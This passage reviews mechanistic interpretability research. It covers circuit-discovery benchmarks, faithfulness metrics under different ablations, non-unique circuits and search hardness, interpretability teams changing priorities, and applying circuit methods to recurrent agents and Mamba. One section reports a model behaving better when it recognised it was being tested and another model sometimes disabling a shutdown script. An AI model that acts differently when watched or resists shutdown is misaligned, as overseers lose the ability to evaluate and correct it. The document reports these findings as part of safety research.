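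The methods rank differently when judged by how well they recover the known circuit. EAP with mean ablation did better on this measure than EAP with corrupted prompts (0.78 against 0.73), but its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small was much worse (0.29 against 0.03). The benchmark uses corrupted prompts to score every circuit, which favours methods that also use them to find circuits.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, the ones people hope to understand. The integral runs evenly over the proportion of edges, so circuits with more than 5% of the edges get 95% of the weight. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of 1 from 5% onwards would get a CMD of about 0.03. EAP-IG gets that score on IOI in GPT-2 small, so the score alone doesn't establish that a good small circuit exists.

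Later entries improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the edge scores of several methods and achieved the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43. Another team repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. This method had a CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Qwen but 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. In a separate test on Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second-best on the other two.

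### The same circuit under different ablations

A benchmark can at least hold the ablation fixed. Between studies it varies, and this can change the verdict on a circuit completely. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, who wrote *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the IOI circuit, changing one choice at a time:

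| Change | Effect on the circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use activations from other prompts instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions at which each head belongs to the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 87%. They described their circuit as edges at particular positions, so the fairest test is to ablate all other edges and positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

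The order of averaging can change a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average the logit differences first, both averages are 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

A good average score can also hide prompts on which the circuit matches the model poorly. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting a circuit's worst-case score as well as its average.

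Their work also helps explain why ACDC recovered the known circuits of two compiled transformers with zero ablation but not with resampling in Conmy and colleagues' tests. In one of these models, the reference circuit includes an edge that carries only the positions of the tokens. The model needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every prompt. Once Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, ACDC and the two other methods they tried recovered it perfectly in both models.

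They conclude that a set of prompts determines a best circuit only once someone has chosen the ablation. Someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the decision to produce a name at all should use zero ablation, while someone who wants only the choice between the names should use an average over similar sentences. This seems right, and it makes a faithfulness score nearly meaningless without a full description of the ablation.

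### When the worse circuit gets the better score

One might hope that a fixed procedure would at least rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the model. For each circuit they measured two things:

- **Faithfulness**, $F$, is how closely the circuit's output distribution matches the model's on 100 validation prompts, measured by KL divergence.
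- **Held-out behaviour**, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit gives a valid year.

They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher $Q$ had the lower $F$. They always measured $Q$ by resampling, even when they changed the ablation used for $F$.

They first used known circuits, without any search, for fourteen tasks, four in ordinary language models and ten in small models built to contain a given circuit. They made variants of each circuit by swapping some of its parts for an equal number from outside it. With resampling, $F$ misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of variants in the ordinary language models. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of the pairs for Greater-Than, which is about the rate expected from choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit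 that $F$ ranked higher had a $Q$ about 26 percentage points lower on average.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method returned. For the ordinary language models, with resampling used for both $F$ and $Q$, the results were:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss of $Q$ in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
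| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

These rates are high, but the losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is about one prompt, so many pairs were nearly tied and chance may have decided some of them. For example, EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than had an average $Q$ of 99.7%, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

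Some disagreement is also inevitable because $F$ and $Q$ measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that reverses these numbers has a KL divergence from the model of less than 0.001 but gives the wrong answer. On another prompt, the model might give 0.95 and 0.05. A circuit that gives 0.70 and 0.30 then has a divergence of 0.20 but gives the right answer. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is the better explanation.

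Changing the score doesn't remove the problem, however. Logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs from ordinary language models, probability difference 17.6%, and KL divergence 18.0%. Across all three types of ablation, all three scores ranked the wrong circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The loss was at least 5 points in 144 of these, or less than 1% of all comparisons.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces these signals. A circuit may then score well because it copes with the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they did the following:

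1. Choose a random group of connections outside the circuits.
2. Give those connections the signals they carry in the intact model, and leave the other replacements in place.
3. Check whether $F$ now favours the circuit with the higher $Q$.
4. If it does, check the same connections on the held-out prompts.

They tried up to 50 groups for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one group corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, a group of the smallest size they tried, typically the connections into a single node, was enough.

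This is good evidence that the replaced signals influence the ranking, because the circuits stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that restoring signals makes rankings more accurate. With 50 attempts per pair, a fragile ranking could change by chance, so the 96 needs comparing with how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. The restored signals can also carry information that the circuit wouldn't have computed, which is why Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not a new score.

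$Q$ has the same weakness as $F$, the score it is used to check. It also comes from runs that replace all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so the "better" circuit is only the one that better reproduces the model's answers under resampling. Part of the high error rate with zero ablation may be the disagreement between ablations that Miller and colleagues found. For the rates of 13.2% to 24.4%, $F$ and $Q$ used the same kind of ablation, so the reversals must come from the difference between the two measures or between the two sets of prompts.

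There is some reason to trust $Q$ anyway, because it falls when a circuit that researchers have good independent reasons to believe in is damaged. When Geng and colleagues replaced a tenth of the edges in the published IOI circuit, $Q$ fell from 99% to 87%, and when they replaced half, it fell to 53%. But Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit could match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Neither a high $Q$ nor a high faithfulness score can rule that out.

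## Whether a behaviour has one circuit, and what finding it tells

A behaviour may have more than one circuit, although researchers usually write about "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit" as if there were only one. If several different subgraphs match the model equally well, even a faithfulness score that always ranked circuits correctly couldn't identify the right one. The only sure way to count them is to test every possible subgraph, which is feasible only in very small networks.

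### Thousands of explanations of XOR

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports such a count for a network that computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers asked whether the network's explanation is identifiable, a term from statistics that here means it is the only explanation that passes the chosen tests.

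One of their two searches started from circuits. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and kept the 85 that got every answer right. For each one, they looked for logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

One neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose it outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any output above 0.3 counts as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 0.7. Both descriptions fit the activations, but they lead to different accounts of what the later neurons do.

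The other search started from algorithms. There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler gates, and the researchers tested two of them:

| Inputs A, B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines them with AND. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then combines them with OR. To test whether a group of neurons holds the value of "not both", the researchers copy its activations from one run into another. If they copy them from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), "not both" changes from 1 to 0, so the network's output should also change from 1 to 0. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.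 The researchers found 159 ways of matching the two algorithms to neurons that had an accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm, so by this test the network runs both.

They repeated the experiment on other logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

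The test for circuits is lenient, which inflates their number. A circuit only has to give correct answers, so one with a harmless extra neuron counts as a new circuit. A test for completeness or minimality would remove some of these. But the researchers report that choosing the sparsest circuit still leaves more than one explanation, and the swapping test is much stricter.

The implications for large models are less clear. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. But the layers in which they counted circuits had only three neurons each, so the count still comes from a tiny network.

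They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does this may be good enough. For those who want more, the researchers suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out. That division seems sensible, but someone who wants to control a network by editing it has to know which neurons to change, and two circuits that give the same answers may point to different ones.

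### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract many circuits for one task and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the original five again. The model should predict the target next.

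The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC on three separately generated sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits. They chose ACDC because EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy. In every model above 70 million parameters, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. In all five models, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

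At first sight, the models seemed to handle rare and common words differently. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were larger. They also transferred better. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on the two commoner bands, while circuits from the commoner bands managed only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Circuits from the same band also had more edges in common than circuits from different bands:

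| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

(Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit.)

The differences between the two columns are statistically reliable but small. In the largest model, repeating the search with new prompts from the same band replaced roughly 44% of a circuit's edges.

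To find out whether the remaining differences meant anything, the researchers sorted the edges by how many conditions they appeared in. They started with the edges found in all five, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy improved in each condition. Their measure is

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average improvement in the other conditions}}{\text{improvement in the condition where the edges were found}}$$

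Suppose that adding the edges found only for rare words raises accuracy from 0.20 to 0.70 on rare words and from 0.20 to an average of 0.68 in the other conditions. The transfer efficiency is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, so the edges are hardly specific to rare words. The measured efficiencies ranged from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by only 1–3%, so the added edges were useful, but not specifically for the band where they were found. Only 1–2% of them reappeared when the researchers repeated the search. Their small advantage on the original band disappeared under zero ablation.

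The researchers call this phantom specialisation. They suggest that a model has several routes that can do the same job, and that ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, keeps different routes depending on the prompts it is given.

A method that never finds differences would have given the same result, so they also tested theirs on one case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed differences smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, or differences at particular token positions.

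The title's "one mechanism" also needs some qualification. In models above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. But the edges shared by all five conditions recovered much less, from 71.4% in the smallest model to 13.7% in the largest. The earlier circuits therefore do the same thing, and largely use the same previous-token and induction heads to do it, but the edges common to every circuit can't do the task alone.

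This is a good reason to distrust comparisons based only on overlap. It doesn't undermine Rai and colleagues' evidence that one dataset can contain several mechanisms, because that evidence came from testing whether circuits transferred.

### Shared by every task

A stable core is informative only if it is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard versions of the ARC science questions. They measured how consistent and how specific the circuits were. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same units appear from one example to the next, and specific if ablating it harms performance on its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would.

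They scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was then every unit that appeared in at least half of the examples. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of the average example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they used

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

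where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. If ablating the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition, and ablating the other five circuits costs 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

The results depended almost entirely on the size of the units:

| Units and scoring method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
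| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks vary little between examples, but they also vary little between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The choice of method made more difference than the task. Circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

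Building circuits from SAE features instead of neurons didn't solve the problem either. In Gemma-2-2B, the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism and that neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole. Their conclusion about heads and MLP blocks partly reflects how they tested specificity. They set each unit's output to zero, which removes everything it does for any task. If an MLP block did one thing for addition and something unrelated for IOI, ablating it would damage both. They reached the same conclusions using averages instead of zeros, but an average also removes most of what a block contributes to other tasks. Replacing the block's activation with one from a closely matched corrupted prompt would come nearer to removing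 only what the task needs.

The low consistency of neurons is also less surprising given that the same method can use different features on different inputs. For example, the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for the last digits of 36 and 59 would not help it add 48 and 27. The few neurons that recur seem to matter, because ablating them did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size on every task except Boolean logic and IOI.

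Both studies find that a circuit's finer details vary a lot from one extraction to the next, and that coarse units hide this variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows the effect of coarse units directly. A circuit's apparent accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points if researchers keep all of a component's outgoing edges whenever the circuit contains one of them.

For the Pythia circuits, the researchers treat a shared core as a sign that one mechanism copies both rare and common words. But Li and Subramani found a shared core even among unrelated tasks, so sharing alone can't be evidence of a common algorithm. The copying result has better support than overlap alone, because it rests on transfer tests and the core contains the heads that earlier work would predict. Still, the researchers didn't check how much of that core the same Pythia models need for unrelated tasks, so some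 of it may be general-purpose.

### Where a circuit ends

A more basic objection is that a circuit needs a boundary, and the network may not have one. If the addition circuit includes the 14 shared MLP blocks, much of it isn't specific to addition, but without them it can't work on its own.

Comparing clean and corrupted prompts does provide a boundary, but, as with the Mary-and-John sentences, the boundary depends on the question as well as on the network. This is fine as long as the researcher states the question, but it means that a model has no fixed set of circuits.

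Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input. They also note that shared parts may benefit the model, since general methods for finding and combining information are useful in new situations. On this view, the shared core is worth studying for its own sake.

A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, raised the related possibility that there might be a good explanation for each small region of the data but none that covers all of it. Attribution graphs are already somewhat like this, since each one explains a single prompt.

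### How hard the search is

Even with an agreed question and boundary, finding the smallest circuit may be infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 of them. An algorithm might not need to try them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that, under standard assumptions, many such problems have no algorithm that is efficient in every case.

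One of these problems asks whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output on a given input. Checking a proposed circuit is quick because it only requires running the circuit on that input. Finding one is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to thousands of difficult problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Fast here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking it can be infeasible, since 100 on-off inputs can be combined in $2^{100}$ ways.

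Adolfi and colleagues show that many of the problems stay hard even when quantities such as the network's depth or the circuit's size are limited. Many also stay hard when an approximate answer is acceptable, such as a circuit close to the smallest size.

Some weaker requests are easy. For example, one can ask for a circuit that works and has at least one unit it can't do without:

1. Put the units in any order.
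2. Remove the first half and check whether the output survives.
3. If it does, remove half of the units that are left in the order. If it doesn't, restore half of those just removed.
4. Keep narrowing the range until removing a single further unit changes the output.

With 158 nodes, this takes about eight runs. But the result may still contain many units that do nothing, so the guarantee is weak.

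These proofs concern the worst case for multilayer perceptrons in general, including networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks may be much easier. Practical methods such as ACDC and EAP-IG don't contradict the proofs, because they aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, yet software for it often works very well.

However, route-planning software can often prove that its answer is within, say, 1% of the best possible, while circuit searches give no such bound. When ACDC returns a circuit with 68 edges, nobody knows whether one with 30 would have done as well. The hardness proofs therefore give us reason to expect that even better heuristics will need separate tests, but not that they will fail. The proofs also don't show how many circuits a behaviour has, since a unique circuit could be just as hard to find.

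### Two laboratories change course

The difficulty of finding circuits matters most to those who hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. As testingthewaters recalls, Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that doing so would help explain safety problems in existing models and perhaps anticipate problems in future ones. Two of the laboratories best known for such work have since changed their priorities.

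Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off and that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding. The critics know the methods well, since they include the inventor of attribution patching and the lead developers of ACDC and AtP\*.

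Their main complaint is that reconstruction scores gave them poor feedback. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and improved these scores, but couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more when they tried to use the features for specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

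Simpler methods also did well. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations for this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features worked no better. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

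The team now starts from a problem relevant to safety, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and first tries the methods that take the least work. Nanda and colleagues still see a place for circuits. They call reverse-engineering "one bet among many" and say that researchers who already have cross-layer transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool. They also value SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. But they expect a stronger justification for work on very small models such as GPT-2 small, the subject of most of the classic circuit studies.

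A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to account for a model's mechanisms completely, but was having more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

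The two teams reached similar conclusions for partly different reasons. In 2025, DeepMind's team was impressed by how much one could learn from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey worries that this is becoming less true, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. That makes looking inside the model more important, even if the aim is no longer to explain all of it. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic's team is continuing to study the causes of unwanted behaviour and the basic science of how models think and generalise, and tracing a circuit could contribute to either.

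### The case for continuing

The equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on reverse-engineering, according to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team who worked on its weight-sparse models, gives two main reasons to continue. First, a detailed explanation can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. Second, if people understand why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

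The essay also disputes the claim that the field lacks feedback. Each head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels, whereas the circuits in weight-sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in all. They also pass a somewhat harder test, in which the ablated parts take their average values over all the training text instead of over similar prompts. This is progress, although the models were built to be easy to interpret. The essay accepts that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest available measures.

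OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes a similar trade-off. It acknowledges that mechanistic interpretability has been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning, but argues that interpretability could in principle explain more and that the written reasoning may stop being informative.

Others doubt that a full explanation exists in any form people could use. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may not reduce to anything a person can grasp, just as people can't spell out how they make their own decisions. There may be no intelligible process behind the model's behaviour.

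A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that to be certain of even one answer about a model, a researcher has to know that no hidden structure elsewhere would overturn it. Backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make this hard, and the existence of many equivalent circuits makes it harder. A researcher who wants to change a behaviour can use any circuit that predicts the effects of the change. But showing that a model has no other way of producing a dangerous behaviour requires ruling out all the alternatives, and finding one faithful circuit doesn't do that.

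## Adapting circuit discovery to recurrent reinforcement-learning networks

Ruling out alternatives is harder still when the network has a memory and acts in a changing environment. The studies so far mostly explained a single prediction on a fixed text. A game-playing agent chooses a move, sees the result and chooses again, perhaps for hundreds of steps, and something it saw early on can affect what it does much later. The same tools apply, but most need adjusting. Few researchers have tried them on such agents, so much of the evidence comes from recurrent networks that process text or model the brain.

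### Observations, actions and hidden state

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each time step, takes an action and gets a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

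If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

A single observation often doesn't show everything the agent needs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained some of their agents in mazes of 10×10 squares, where the agent sees only the 3×3 squares around it. A recurrent network can cope with this because it carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. In the simplest kind, which Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023) describe in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, the update is

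$$h_t = \tanh(W_o\, o_t + W_h\, h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, and the weights $W_o$, $W_h$ and $b$ are the same at every step.

Many recurrent networks also have gates, which help them to keep information for longer. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and multiplies by something else. A typical gated update is

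$$h_t = g_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t)\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is a proposed new value. When the gate $g_t$ is 1, the old value survives unchanged, and when it is 0, the new one replaces it.

### Unrolling the loop

The graph of a recurrent network contains loops, because the hidden state feeds into itself. ACDC can't search such a graph, since it works backwards from the output and requires the nodes to be ordered. Unrolling the network removes the loops by giving every node a separate copy for each time step, so that recurrent edges run only from earlier copies to later ones. Training already relies on unrolling. Schlegel and colleagues explain that the usual algorithm computes gradients as if the unrolled network were one large network with shared weights.

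Unrolling makes the graph much bigger. Suppose a convolutional recurrent network has 3 layers of 32 channels, or 96 channels in total. Each channel is a grid of values that the network computes with the same weights at every location. The network runs through its layers 3 times before each action, like the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024). Each run is called a tick, so an episode of 50 steps has 150 ticks, and the unrolled graph has 96 × 150 = 14,400 copies of channels. If every channel could affect every channel on the next tick, there would be 96 × 96 = 9,216 connections between channels, but 9,216 × 149 = 1,373,184 edges between their copies.

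The researcher therefore has to decide whether a node is a channel or a channel at a single tick. Treating each channel as one node gives 96 nodes, so the search is manageable and the circuit corresponds to actual weights, but including a channel means including it at every tick. Treating each channel at each tick as a separate node gives 14,400 nodes. The circuit can then show that a channel matters only at step 12, but the search is far larger and the result may apply only to episodes in which the same thing happens at step 12.

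Transformers raise the same question about token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the errors caused by summing an edge's scores over all positions. For example, an edge with an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another would total 0 and look useless. An edge with an effect of 0.2 at each of 50 positions would total 10 and rank above an edge with an effect of 8 at a single position.

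Both problems occur in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges twice, once letting scores with opposite signs cancel across positions and once not. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different samples of the data. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of their total changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for different samples. On the Greater-Than task, circuits with separate edges for each position needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits to be about as faithful.

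This works easily for Greater-Than because every prompt has the same structure. For less regular prompts, Haklay and colleagues label spans of tokens by their role, then add up the scores within each span and average over prompts. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labeled as the subject, even though they have different lengths. Circuits found using labels that a language model generated and applied were about as faithful as those found using labels written by hand.

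An agent's episodes are even less regular, since at step 20 the agent might be at a door in one episode and in a corridor in another. The natural labels would be events, such as first seeing a key or reaching a junction. Labeling by event gives a node count between 96 and 14,400, but the researcher has to know which events matter before finding the circuit.

### Following names through Mamba

Mamba is a recurrent language model, not a reinforcement-learning agent, but it shows how well position-specific methods work when information has to pass through a hidden state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a version with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Where a transformer uses attention, each layer of Mamba updates a state:

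$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the state at token $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The entries of $A_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, determine how much of the old state is kept. If an entry is 0.9 for ten tokens in a row, 35% of the old value remains. $A_t$ and $B_t$ both depend on the input, so the model can retain information from some tokens longer than from others. Before this update, a short convolution mixes each token with the two before it.

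In Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's prompts, three people go somewhere, two of them give something to the third, and the model has to name the third person. The model gets about 96% of these prompts right. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used resampling to patch each layer's input at one token position at a time, so they kept only the prompt templates that put the names in the same positions. Patching layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

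They then looked for the layers that move information between positions. They first blocked this movement in every layer by feeding corrupted activations into its convolution, and therefore also into its state. Then they restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 was also in every final set, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to process each token mostly separately, which patching its input could not have shown.

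The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward, so the state records a name only when the model processes the following token. Someone who ablated the input to the state only at the name's own position would miss the step that records it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same delay in a smaller Mamba model, whose induction circuits otherwise resembled those in transformers.

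Once Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found where to intervene, they could change the model's answer by subtracting the average activation for one name and adding the average for another. The model then preferred the substituted name more than 95% of the time. The averages for the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but they worked much worse for the names in the second sentence, so the model must represent a repeated name differently.

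Their position-specific version of EAP simply omits the step that sums an edge's scores over positions. It kept many edges from layer 39 at positions before the last token. Removing all of these edges lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so either the model has a backup for them or they hardly matter.

### How long an ablation should last

Separate nodes for each step also allow an ablation to last for one step, several steps or the whole run. The choice matters because a recurrent network can rebuild what the researcher has just removed. Suppose a hidden value follows

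$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 1$$

It settles at 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Compare it with a value that records a cue seen once at the start and follows $h_t = h_{t-1}$ from then on. If we set each to zero for one step, this is what happens:

| | Before | Ablated step | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value rebuilt from a constant input | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
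| Memory of a cue seen once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three steps, the rebuilt value is nearly back to normal, while the memory of the cue is permanently lost. If the agent uses either value only at the third step, a one-step ablation will show that the memory matters but may miss the rebuilt value. Zeroing each value at every step would show that both matter, but not at which step they matter.

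Torre, Viscione and colleagues used longer ablations of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025). They trained recurrent networks, without reinforcement learning, to imitate systems that switch at random between hidden states with different outputs. A small group of "kick neurons" seemed to start the switches. Silencing these neurons or their inputs throughout 60-step runs stopped the switching, but silencing control neurons did not.

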